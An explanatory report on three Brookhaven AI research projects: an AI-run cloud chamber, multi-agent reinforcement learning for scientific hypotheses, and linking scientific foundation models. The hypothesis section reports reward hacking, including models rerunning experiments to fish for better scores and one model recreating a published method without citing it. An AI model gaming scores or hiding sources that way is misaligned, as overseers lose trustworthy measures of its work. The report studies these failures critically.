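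Real clouds are hard to measure because they keep changing. Brookhaven's atmospheric scientists have flown instrumented aircraft through clouds, but a cloud changes between passes. They also led TRACER, a year-long study of aerosols and storms around Houston that began in October 2021. A chamber can't match the scale of these field studies, but researchers can set and repeat the conditions inside it.

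### Making a cloud from warm and cold air

A convection chamber has a warm, wet floor and a cold, wet ceiling. Warm air rises, cold air sinks, and the two mix. Both are saturated, with a relative humidity of 100%, but their mixture is supersaturated. This example uses equal parts of air at 20°C and 0°C. Vapor pressure is the part of the air's pressure due to water vapor.

| Air | Temperature | Vapor pressure (hectopascals) |
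|---|---|---|
| Saturated air from the floor | 20°C | 23.4 |
| Saturated air from the ceiling | 0°C | 6.1 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 10°C | 14.8 |
| Saturated air at the mixture's temperature | 10°C | 12.3 |

The mixture has about 20% more vapor than saturated air at 10°C. This supersaturation occurs because the saturation value rises faster at higher temperatures, so the average of the two starting values is higher than the saturation value at the average temperature. Halving the temperature difference, with the floor at 15°C and the ceiling at 5°C, would cut the supersaturation by about three-quarters, to 5%.

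A real chamber falls well short of these figures because vapor also condenses on the side walls and on the droplets. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied a cloud in Michigan Tech's Pi Chamber in *A Model Intercomparison Study of Mixed-Phase Clouds in a Laboratory Chamber* (2025). The floor was at 4°C, the side walls at −12°C and the ceiling at −16°C. Mixing air from the floor and ceiling alone would give a supersaturation of about 25%. In a detailed simulation, it was about 6% before particles were added, and it drops further once droplets form.

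Researchers start the cloud by injecting aerosol particles, usually table salt. Droplets grow on the salt and eventually fall out or hit a wall, while fresh salt replaces what the cloud loses. The cloud can stay in this steady state for hours, long enough to repeat a measurement many times.

### Brookhaven's chamber

Brookhaven's chamber, named Nephos after the Greek word for cloud, has a cubic interior 43 inches (1.1 m) on each side. Liquid coolant chills the ceiling and two of the side panels, and resistance wires heat the floor and the other two sides. Researchers can rearrange the six panels, each of which has its own temperature control. The Pi Chamber, which is about as tall but 2 m wide, has only three temperature zones: top, bottom and sides. Separate control of the side panels lets the Brookhaven team create more varied patterns of airflow but also gives them more settings to get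 right.

These are the only two convection cloud chambers in the United States, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab Builds Successful 'Cloud in a Box'*. Shaw, who holds a joint appointment at Brookhaven, was central to developing both. The laboratory paid for Nephos from its internal research fund. Brookhaven had built an earlier cloud chamber in 1948, probably to track subatomic particles, the usual purpose of such devices at the time.

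In the first tests, the team injected salt particles 60 nanometers across and lit the chamber with a thin sheet of green laser light. The first particles quickly took up the available vapor and formed bright filaments of droplets that traced the swirling air. As the team added more salt, the humidity fell below saturation, leaving only haze, damp particles too small to count as cloud droplets. Sedlacek presents these tests as demonstrations, and they do not yet answer any question about rain.

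Brookhaven is also developing instruments that can observe the cloud without disturbing it. The most advanced is a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times the returning light to map the cloud in slices about a centimeter thick. In tests at Michigan Tech, it detected fewer droplets near the top of the cloud than in the middle, according to Brookhaven's *Ultra-high-resolution Lidar Reveals Hidden Cloud Structures*. Dry air mixes in from above and evaporates some of the droplets near the top, and larger droplets sink because turbulence is weaker there. Many atmospheric models leave out this sinking or use the same fall speed for every droplet.

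The project's industry partner, Quantum Computing Inc., may contribute to this work. The company also makes optical equipment, and in 2024 it won its fifth NASA project, to support lidar missions, according to the company's *Quantum Computing, Inc. Receives Award to Support NASA in Quantum Sensing Solutions* (2024). The roles of the company, Columbia and Stony Brook in the cloud project are not public. Michigan Tech has the closest ties to the project, and Shaw leads a separate Genesis Mission project on droplet collisions that Brookhaven has joined.

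### How AI could control the cloud

Shaw compares the planned system to a self-driving car. The scientist would choose the destination, a type of cloud, without having to find the right settings by trial and error.

Trial and error would be slow. Nephos has six panel temperatures and a salt supply to set, and trying three values of each would mean testing 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The Pi Chamber takes about half an hour to settle after salt injection begins. If Nephos is similar, testing every combination would take more than six weeks of continuous running, not counting the time needed to change the panel temperatures.

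The public descriptions include few details of the control loop, but it would probably start with a request such as "100 droplets per cubic centimeter, each about 10 micrometers across, for two hours." The language model would turn this into numerical targets and choose initial settings based on earlier runs or a simulation. Instruments would measure the resulting cloud, and software would combine their readings to estimate its temperature, humidity, and droplet number and size. The system would compare that estimate with the request, adjust the panels or the salt supply, wait for the cloud to respond and measure again.

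The project's title calls the AI "multimodal", meaning it handles several kinds of data. For a cloud chamber, these could include temperature readings, camera images, lidar profiles and counts of droplets by size. The system can easily misjudge a cloud if it relies on a single instrument, as these two invented clouds illustrate. The last three columns compare each cloud with the one the scientist requested.

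| Cloud | Droplets per cubic centimeter | Droplet diameter | Scattered light | Liquid water | Radar echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 100 | 10 micrometers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual | 25 | 20 micrometers | 1 | 2 | 16 |

The light a droplet scatters is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter, so both clouds would look equally bright on camera. Its radar echo is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter when the droplet is much smaller than the wavelength, so the actual cloud's echo would be 16 times stronger. An instrument that counts and sizes individual droplets would also reveal the difference.

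The remedy is to inject more salt. More droplets would share the same vapor, so each would be smaller. If they became too small, the system could raise the temperature difference between floor and ceiling to supply more vapor. Too much salt would turn the cloud to haze, as it did in the first tests.

Comparing readings from different instruments would also help the system detect faults, such as moisture on a window that dims the camera's view. *Droplet Nucleation In a Rapid Expansion Aerosol Chamber*, a 2025 paper, similarly recommends tracking dry particles and droplets together with temperature and vapor, including how they vary from place to place and over time. Brookhaven plans to add fluorescent dye that reveals which particles have become droplets, and a high-frequency radar for drizzle. If these are not ready in time, the nine-month project may have to rely on simpler instruments.

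Ordinary feedback loops can hold each panel at its chosen temperature, as they already do in the Pi Chamber. The Pi Chamber's panels change temperature by at most about 1°C a minute, according to *A laboratory facility to study gas-aerosol-cloud interactions in a turbulent environment* (Chang, Bench and colleagues, 2016), so a language model is fast enough to choose new settings.

The team could measure the benefit of AI by giving the same target clouds to the AI system, an experienced scientist and an optimizer without a language model, then comparing how quickly each produced the clouds and how steady the clouds stayed. Five half-hour attempts at each of twenty targets would take 50 hours per method, which is practical within nine months.

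### From the chamber to a model's formula

Chamber measurements inform weather models indirectly. Researchers first use the measurements to test a detailed simulation of the chamber, then use the simulation to explore conditions they have not measured. They look for a simple relationship in the results, put it into a large-scale model as a formula and compare the model's predictions with real clouds.

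In *Cloud droplet size distribution and optical properties only weakly linked* (2025), Gali, Fahandezh Sadi and colleagues carried out the first three steps with the Pi Chamber to find out whether a model needs to track the size of aerosol particles or only their number. In 12 experiments, they injected salt particles of three sizes, at low and high concentrations, with the floor either 9°C or 18°C warmer than the ceiling. They then simulated 45 cases to cover a wider range of conditions.

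Increasing the particles' diameter from 50 to 250 nanometers usually made little difference to the droplets. The exception was a cloud with many particles and a small temperature difference, where the larger particles more than doubled the amount of light the cloud blocked. A model could therefore use a simpler formula based on the number of particles for most conditions, and would have to include their size mainly in polluted air with weak updrafts.

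Correcting the number of droplets in a model also changes the rain it predicts. In many models, cloud water turns into drizzle more slowly when there are more droplets. Suppose the rate is proportional to 1/*N*^1.8, where *N* is the number of droplets per cubic centimeter, which is close to a widely used formula. If a model predicts 150 droplets per cubic centimeter but a formula based on chamber data gives 100, the correction roughly doubles the drizzle rate, without anyone having to measure drizzle in the chamber.

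The weakest step is relating conditions in the chamber to those in the atmosphere. Gali and colleagues link the temperature difference to updraft strength and the salt supply to pollution, but only in general terms. A modeler would need a way to convert, say, an 18°C difference into the supersaturation of a particular cloud. Another Genesis Mission project, led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, addresses part of this problem. According to Michigan Tech, a project partner, the team will use AI to develop a formula for how small variations in water vapor affect droplets, and put it into a weather model.

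### How well a small box represents a real cloud

Nephos is about a meter tall, so drops have very little time to grow by collisions before they reach the bottom. A droplet 0.02 mm across sinks at about 1 cm a second in still air and would fall through the chamber in about a minute and a half, although turbulence can keep it up longer. A drizzle drop 0.2 mm across would fall through in less than two seconds. In a real cloud, drops can keep growing for tens of minutes.

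*A Concept of a Convection-Cloud Chamber to Study Aerosol-Cloud-Drizzle Interactions* (Shaw, 2026) describes simulations of chambers 1 m and 9 m tall. Droplet collisions produced little growth in the shorter chamber but substantial drizzle in the taller one. Nephos is therefore better suited to studying how droplets form and first grow than to studying rain. Brookhaven designed it so that a second cube could go on top, which would give droplets more time to grow.

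Shaw, Sedlacek and their colleagues have proposed building the 9-meter chamber, which would be 3 meters wide and have about 60 times the volume of Nephos. Michigan Tech describes Nephos as a place to test technology for such a chamber, where the number of settings could overwhelm a human operator. AI control may be more valuable there than in Nephos.

Chamber clouds also differ from real ones in having walls around them. Wang and colleagues compared ten model configurations of the Pi Chamber, each tuned to reproduce the same liquid cloud. To match it, modelers who simulated the whole chamber had to assume that between 30% and 80% of the side walls was wet, depending on the model. When ice crystals were added, the models showed the same general trend but differed on whether the whole cloud would freeze. Most models that included the region near the floor kept some liquid droplets there. A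 model can thus match one chamber cloud for the wrong reasons, so an automated system that quickly produced many different clouds would test models more rigorously.

The chamber's air also becomes supersaturated differently from air in most real clouds, which cools as it rises and expands. Supersaturation in those clouds usually stays below 1%, but it can reach several percent in the chamber, where warm and cold air mix at constant pressure. Sedlacek considers the result similar to a layered cloud with well-mixed air, which is a reasonable comparison for low ocean clouds but a poor one for a thunderstorm. Chang and colleagues make a more modest case for such chambers, arguing that a good laboratory experiment isolates particular processes under known conditions and does not try to reproduce a cloud's full complexity.

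### Forecasting storms such as Sandy

Hamann, Brookhaven's chief AI scientist, made a much broader claim for the project, telling Ocasio that it would investigate why it rains heavily and how severe weather starts. He said that understanding and forecasting events like Superstorm Sandy requires research "like that."

Condensing vapor releases heat that helps power storms, and forecasting models rely on cloud formulas to calculate both the heat and the rain. Shaw has also said that interactions between aerosols and cloud particles directly affect how coarse models simulate the atmosphere, including for storm forecasting.

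But Sandy is a poor example of what this chamber could improve. Much of the storm's damage around New York in 2012 came from seawater that its winds pushed ashore, so forecasters most needed to predict its path, size and wind speed. They warned of its turn toward the coast several days ahead without data from such a chamber. Sandy's clouds were also many kilometers deep and contained ice and strong updrafts, none of which Nephos reproduced in its first tests.

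The Department of Energy placed the project under a challenge called "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", which is mainly about forecasting water supplies weeks to years ahead. Better formulas for droplets and drizzle would contribute more directly to that goal, though researchers would still have to show that they work in a full weather or climate model.

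## Training teams of AI agents to propose scientific hypotheses

Yihui Ren's project, MARS (short for "scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement learning for Scientific hypothesis generation"), would train AI agents on tasks such as reading papers and analyzing data, then connect them in a network. Brookhaven National Laboratory expects the network to generate better hypotheses than today's AI models can. In its project description, the lab doesn't name a field of science or explain how it would measure whether the hypotheses are better.

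The project probably falls under focus area 19-B, in which the Department of Energy asked for AI that combines papers, experimental data, simulation results and images to find gaps in current knowledge and propose testable hypotheses. *MARS²* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) also train groups of agents with reinforcement learning, but neither system appears to be connected to Brookhaven's.

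### Attempt, score, adjustment

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps: a model makes an attempt, a person or program scores it, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A language model writes by choosing one word or part of a word at a time, each with some probability, and the adjustment slightly changes those probabilities. The method needs a way to score attempts, but it doesn't require showing the model a correct answer.

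A score means little by itself, because 0.4 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Suppose four hypotheses about the same data have an average score of 0.5:

| Hypothesis | Score | Distance from the average | Effect of training |
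|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | Discouraged |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | Slightly discouraged |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | Slightly discouraged |
| D | 1.0 | +0.5 | Strongly reinforced |

The original version of GRPO also divides each distance by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.3 here, so D's +0.5 becomes +1.67 and A's −0.3 becomes −1. After training on these scores, the model will be slightly more likely to write something like D on similar questions. If all four hypotheses had scored 0.4, every distance would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

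The calculation is the same whether or not the scores are right. If D scored 1.0 only because it sounded impressive, training would push the model toward impressive-sounding hypotheses. Even when the scores are right, the model may stop producing unusual ideas if one style keeps winning, which would be a serious loss in a system meant to find new ones.

### Dividing the work and the credit

In a team of agents, one might read papers, another look for patterns in data, a third propose hypotheses and a fourth criticize them. Georgia Tech (2025) describes AstroAgents, an astrobiology system with separate agents for data analysis, planning and critique. Developers can train each agent on a narrow task that has plenty of examples, and a separate critic may find more flaws in a hypothesis than the agent that proposed it.

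Only the hypothesis is scored, so it is difficult for the training software to calculate how much credit each agent should get. Suppose a reader, a data analyst and a critic produce a hypothesis that scores 0.8. The researchers repeat the run three times, leaving out a different agent each time.

| Agent left out | Score without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Data analyst | 0.2 | 0.6 |
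| Critic | 0.8 | 0 |

Giving all three agents the same reward would reinforce whatever the critic did, even though it contributed nothing. Leaving out each agent in turn is fairer but takes four runs instead of one. The credits also add up to 0.9, more than the score, because the reader and the analyst depended on each other. The critic's credit of zero may also be misleading, since a critic is most useful when the hypothesis is bad.

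Another approach is to reward each agent for its own job, as Liu and colleagues do with a solver, a verifier and a corrector. This works well for problems with known answers, because software can check whether the verifier was right to object. When the verifier objects to a new hypothesis, nobody knows yet whether the objection is right.

*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) is closer to what MARS proposes. Its agents build trees of hypotheses by revising earlier ones, and the software divides the credit using a record of their contributions. After two rounds of self-improvement, the average quality score across four areas of life science rose 11%, from 4.86 to 5.39. Those scores came from an automated evaluation on the project's own benchmark, so they may partly reflect how well the system learned to produce hypotheses that the evaluator scores highly. The researchers also asked experts to review the hypotheses.

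### Scoring a hypothesis before anyone has tested it

MARS will depend most on where its scores come from. Each of the main options can leak the answer, and each has weaknesses that the agents could learn to exploit during training, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

| Source of the score | How a model could game it | How the answer could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Write persuasively or follow the experts' tastes | The experts may know how a similar experiment turned out |
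| AI judge | Use wording that the judge happens to favor | The judge may have read the result during its own training |
| Rediscovery of known results | Write hypotheses vague enough to match many results | The model may have read the result |
| Real experiments | Repeat a noisy experiment until it gives a good result | The model may train on data reserved for testing |

Experts understand the subject but work slowly. Rating 10,000 hypotheses at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A model that had learned experts' preferences could rate them much faster. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can predict which proposal experienced researchers prefer, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. But experts often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter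 of the decisions. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun.

An AI judge can score every attempt at low cost. The judge in *COGTRL* (2026) rates the steps of a proposed research method from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including plausibility, novelty and testability. *EvoIdeator* (2026) used a checklist as the reward to train a model with only 4 billion parameters, which outperformed much larger models on key scientific criteria. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to satisfy a checklist, but weaker evidence that its ideas would work.

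The choice of criteria can also distort the results. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) measures novelty by how little an idea resembles related papers found online, so nonsense could score as novel. *HypoForge* (2026) instead rewards closeness to good hypotheses that people have written, which could penalize a correct but unusual idea. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes "numerous forms of reward hacking" seen in its model's output during training. It uses a group of AI agents as the judge, which should make the score harder to exploit but cannot establish whether a hypothesis is true.

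Rediscovery tests hypotheses against real outcomes. Researchers give a model only what scientists knew before a certain date and check whether its hypotheses match later findings. *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (2024) splits its data by publication date to allow this comparison. The method doesn't work if the model has trained on the later papers, and it gives no credit for a correct idea that nobody has published.

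A related approach is to have a model compare two research ideas and predict which will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone consistently led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first had to train the model on examples of scientific argument.

Real experiments are the best test of a hypothesis but the hardest to repeat thousands of times. FutureHouse (2025) reports that its multi-agent system, Robin, proposed treatments for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and that tests in human retinal cells supported some of its ideas. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings but considers the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision still "often anecdotal".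 Biomedical tests are slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question, whereas a computer can easily check a candidate solution in mathematics.

Experiments that run entirely on a computer are a useful compromise. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Liu and Gonski, 2026) turns difficult collider physics problems into tasks that software scores automatically on a continuous scale. In an initial test, a small language model improved through reinforcement learning without human help. Brookhaven has plenty of collider data for similar tasks. However, these tasks would train agents to find better solutions to problems that physicists have already posed, while MARS is supposed to propose new problems.

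### How good is AI's research judgment?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in AI's favor. It tested models on eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as fine-tuning and selecting training data. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts worked on each problem under the same limits, and the best expert attempt served as the standard.

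The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months.

The models were less inventive than these figures might suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined published components and only 8% altered one. The lack of invention may therefore have more to do with the problems or the time limit than with a weakness peculiar to AI.

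Two of their other experiments are more directly relevant to MARS. In one, they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the scoring method.

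They also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between a crude guess that repeats the previous score and the limit set by random variation. A model that accurate could help MARS discard weak ideas before testing them, but it would still make many mistakes.

Kirgis and colleagues used a less structured test and got much worse results. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

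The main problem was how the agents tested and followed up on their hypotheses. Both reviewers noted that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Generating better hypotheses will therefore achieve little if a system discards them after a poor test.

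The agents also had AI reviewers, and their self-reviews never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. These reviews included many of the human experts' objections, mixed with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the score for reinforcement learning, but note that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

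*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

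By the time Epoch finished the write-up, newer models had apparently learned about the paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly recreating the published method, without mentioning where it came from. A rediscovery test for MARS could become useless just as quickly.

These results come from different models and different kinds of tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Opus 5.5 did well when it had a fixed problem and a clear score to improve. The weaker results came from older models, but also from tasks that required agents to develop a new method or decide what evidence would answer a question. Proposing hypotheses is more like those tasks.

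### A target that keeps moving

In March 2026, the Department of Energy wrote that current language models "fall short of envisioned capabilities" in mathematical reasoning, generating hypotheses from complex data and designing new experiments. Its claim about mathematics is out of date. Zitnik notes that AI methods that generate and check many candidates have improved results on problems open for decades. Its claim about experiments needs qualifying, since a model has now outperformed experts at designing them for well-defined AI problems. Its doubts about hypotheses have held up better, although few studies have tested them directly.

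AI is also speeding up AI research as a whole. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its main finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The increase includes gains from coding and other engineering, so it is only indirect evidence about AI's ability to propose hypotheses.

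If efficiency on Jaffe and Sherburn's problems keeps doubling every three months, it will rise eightfold during a nine-month project. Brookhaven promises to outdo "today's AI models," but a network that beats the models of July 2026 could still do worse than a single model available when the project ends. Ren's team would do well to design a network whose individual agents it can replace with newer ones, although any replacement might need retraining to work with the others.

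### Ren's earlier work and Brookhaven's computing

Ren, a physicist by training, leads Brookhaven's AI Codesign Group. Before he joined the laboratory in 2018, he worked at Virginia Tech on agent-based models, in which simulated people follow rules and interact. Brookhaven's page *Yihui (Ray) Ren* lists a 2018 paper on using "abductive analysis" to model human behavior. Abduction means reasoning from observations to a likely explanation, which is much of the work of generating hypotheses.

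Ren's recent work is more practical. He developed the circuit-design software AutoSizer with Mandal. According to his web page, he also contributed to CircuitSense, a benchmark that tests whether AI can interpret engineering diagrams and reason about them symbolically. That experience would help with the images and data in focus area 19-B. But AutoSizer used a commercial model rather than training one, and little of Ren's published work appears to involve training language models with reinforcement learning. Partners may supply that expertise, but Brookhaven's project list does not name any.

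The team will probably need computers beyond Brookhaven's own. *FM4NPP* (2025), Ren and Park's foundation model for nuclear and particle physics, used the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, a Department of Energy supercomputing center in California. Brookhaven's internal research fund helped pay for that work. MARS could also use the computing that the department has promised to Genesis Mission teams.

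Even with that help, the team could not afford a full research attempt for every score. At Opus 5.5's cost of $282 per attempt, testing 10,000 hypotheses would come to $2.8 million, nearly four times the largest Phase I award. It would be cheaper to use an AI judge for most of the training and run experiments on a small sample.

Brookhaven's data could make that plan more reliable. The laboratory manages data from NSLS-II, RHIC and its Center for Functional Nanomaterials, according to its *New Frontiers in Machine Learning*. Any unpublished findings from its researchers would be useful for rediscovery tests, because no model could have been trained on them. If the judge's scores kept rising while the network got no better at predicting those findings, the team would know that its agents were learning to raise their scores without improving their hypotheses.

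## Combining scientific foundation models into one reasoning system

David Park's project would connect AI models that other Genesis Mission teams are building. Brookhaven National Laboratory describes the goal as "one continuously improving reasoning system" that would speed up discovery and collaboration across the program. The lab has not named the models or the method for connecting them. The project probably falls under focus area 19-C, in which the Department of Energy asked for strong language models that researchers can connect to specialized models and tools, such as those for genomics, materials science or the electric grid.

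Park and his colleagues have already built a specialized model, FM4NPP, for nuclear and particle physics. It performs well in its own subject but can't process questions or produce answers in words, so it is a good example of the kind of model the new project would have to connect.

### A foundation model for particle tracks

FM4NPP interprets data from the time projection chamber, a gas-filled cylinder in the sPHENIX detector, which started up at RHIC in 2023. Charged particles knock electrons loose as they cross the gas, and 48 layers of sensors record where and when those electrons arrive. The chamber's 160,000 channels each take 260 time samples, which divides the volume into 41.6 million cells, nearly all of them empty in any one collision. Software reduces the signals to a few hundred or a few thousand points, each with a position and an energy.

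*FM4NPP* describes training the model, without labels, on more than 11 million simulated proton collisions. For each point, the model had to predict the positions of the nearest points farther from the center. Particles mostly travel outward, so the model can do this well only if it has learned how their paths continue.

The model takes in points one after another, although they have no natural order. The team divided the chamber into 384 boxes, ordered the boxes from the innermost outward, and sorted the points in each box by distance from the center. If the model had predicted the next point in this list, it would have learned the team's sorting rule along with the physics.

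The team built six versions, ranging from 340,000 to 188 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Training the largest took 72 hours on 64 chips. Prediction errors fell steadily with size, as they do in language models, but leveled off at the largest version. Osborn (2025) suggests in *Foundation Models for Nuclear and Particle Physics* that this version may have run short of training data.

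To give the model a new task, researchers leave its parameters unchanged and train a small network, called an adapter, on labeled examples. The adapter that groups points into tracks has 2.4 million parameters, while the one that identifies particles and the one that tags noise have 0.74 million each. The last row of the table shows the best result on each measure from the competing neural networks.

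| Method | True tracks found | Predicted tracks that were correct | Accuracy in identifying particles | Accuracy in tagging noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM4NPP with adapter | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 97.1% |
| Adapter alone | 78.0% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 91.1% |
| Best competitor | 91.8% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 96.5% |

The adapter alone did poorly, which shows that most of the performance comes from FM4NPP. Its advantage is greatest when labels are scarce. At grouping points into tracks, FM4NPP scored 2.9 times as high as the adapter alone with few labeled examples, and 1.3 times as high with plenty. The noise result is nearly a tie, and one competitor did slightly better on another measure of it. On the fast, long tracks that sPHENIX's own software is designed for, FM4NPP found 99.6% and the software found 94.6%.

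FM4NPP's lead in identifying particles is less impressive against a conventional method. *Track Finding and Particle Identification Performance with Particle Physics Foundation Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a formula based on the energy a particle loses in the gas, in a momentum range where the particles are hard to tell apart. The score for each type of particle is the chance that a method would pick it out from a random pair of one particle of that type and one of another, so guessing would score 0.5. For pions, FM4NPP scored 0.792 and the formula 0.774. For kaons, the scores were 0.684 and 0.676.

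Li and colleagues point out that the chamber limits these scores because its designers did not optimize it for identifying particles. FM4NPP's training also targeted positions rather than energy loss. Its clearest gain over conventional software was in finding slow particles, whose paths curl tightly in the magnetic field. Both papers tested the model on simulated collisions, so they don't show how well it would do on sPHENIX's real data.

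### Extending FM4NPP to other detectors

Brookhaven National Laboratory says it is a partner in two other Genesis Mission projects that will train FM4NPP on more kinds of data. Ron Soltz of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads one, on "multimodal enhancements". Gunther Roland of MIT leads the other, which MIT (2026) lists among its selected projects.

In its MIT proposal slides, *Extending FM4NPP Across Silicon Trackers and Lepton Collider Data*, Roland's team proposes adding data from sPHENIX's silicon tracker and from two retired colliders: LEP, which collided electrons with positrons, and HERA, which collided electrons with protons. The HERA data are the closest available match to what the EIC will produce. The team would spend three months each on preparing data, training the model and testing how well it transfers between detectors.

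The slides also propose measures of success. Training on mixed data should beat training on a single kind of data in at least one test with the silicon tracker and one across facilities. For selected tasks, the model should need at most a quarter as many labeled examples as a new model.

The first of these tests is important because training one model on very different kinds of physics can hold it back. Sharma and Sharma (2026) call this "negative transfer" in *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing*. Their remedy is to divide the model into parts and send each input to a suitable one.

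MIT describes its plan as one of three coordinated FM4NPP projects that would merge for Phase II. Livermore's project is presumably another. The third is not identified in the slides but could be Park's, since Li and colleagues list scientific reasoning and tool use among the plans for FM4NPP.

### Four ways to connect models

The simplest way to connect separate models is to let a language model call the specialists as tools. The language model writes a request, the specialist runs, and the result comes back as text or numbers. Neither model needs retraining, and a team can replace a specialist at any time. However, each call requires an extra run, and each kind of question that someone might put to a model like FM4NPP needs an adapter. The method fails when the language model chooses the wrong specialist or misinterprets the result, and it loses any information that doesn't fit into the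 reply. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heterogeneous Scientific Foundation Model Collaboration* that relying on language as the universal interface is a fundamental limit in science. They designed a system called Eywa to bring specialist models into teams of agents.

Training a small network to translate between models can avoid some of that loss. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and the small network learns to convert one model's list into a form that another can use. *Talking with the Latents* (2026) joins a foundation model for astrophysics to a language model to combine their knowledge, and presents the method as transferable to other sciences. In Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Multimodal Foundation Models for Materials*, several specialist models feed one shared representation of a material.

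FM4NPP gives some reason for optimism about translation. Its internal numbers show no obvious grouping by track, but a single linear conversion, the simplest kind, separates the tracks clearly. Translating into language would be harder because it requires many examples that pair the specialist's data with a correct description. A poorly trained translator could lead the language model to give a fluent but wrong description of a collision. The number of translators also grows quickly if models are connected directly to one another. Sixteen models would need 120 two-way translators, compared with 16 if each model were connected to a shared representation. Retraining a specialist can change its internal numbers, so its translators may need retraining too.

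A router costs less to run because it sends each question to the one model most likely to answer it well. In *SciOrch* (2026), for 74% of the questions on a test of scientific reasoning with images, at least one of three general models gave the right answer. A perfect router would score that 74%, almost double the best single model's score. A real router would gain less, because it has to choose before anyone knows which answer is right, and some of the 74% may be lucky guesses. Routing also fails on any question that needs two specialists at once, the kind Park's project addresses. SciOrch therefore trains a small model to split a question into parts and send each to a different model.

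The fourth method merges models by combining their parameters, for example by averaging them. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai et al., 2026) compared 26 ways of combining language models and found that merging worked best on average, scoring 60.1 against 53.5 for all methods. But merging usually requires models with the same internal structure. A model of particle tracks and a model of the electric grid would have no matching parameters to average. Merging might work for the versions of FM4NPP that Livermore and MIT produce, if both teams start from the same trained model and keep its structure.

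Across all the methods and tests, combining models beat the individual models in 61% of cases. Feng and colleagues also found that eight different models did better together than eight copies of one. Adding more models helped less with routing than with exchanging text or merging, perhaps because it is harder to choose from more candidates. All of these were language models, so the results are only a rough guide to combining a language model with something like FM4NPP.

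### One question, two models

Suppose a grid operator asks whether a wind farm will produce more than the 120 megawatts its power line can carry. A weather model predicts a wind speed of 10 meters per second, with a typical error of 0.5. A second model calculates that this wind will produce 100 megawatts, with its own typical error of 5 megawatts. These numbers are invented, but the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a 5% error in speed becomes an error of about 15% in power.

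| What the power model receives | Predicted output | Chance of exceeding 120 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| "10 meters per second" | 100 ± 5 megawatts | About 1 in 30,000 |
| "10 ± 0.5 meters per second" | 100 ± 16 megawatts | A little over 1 in 10 |

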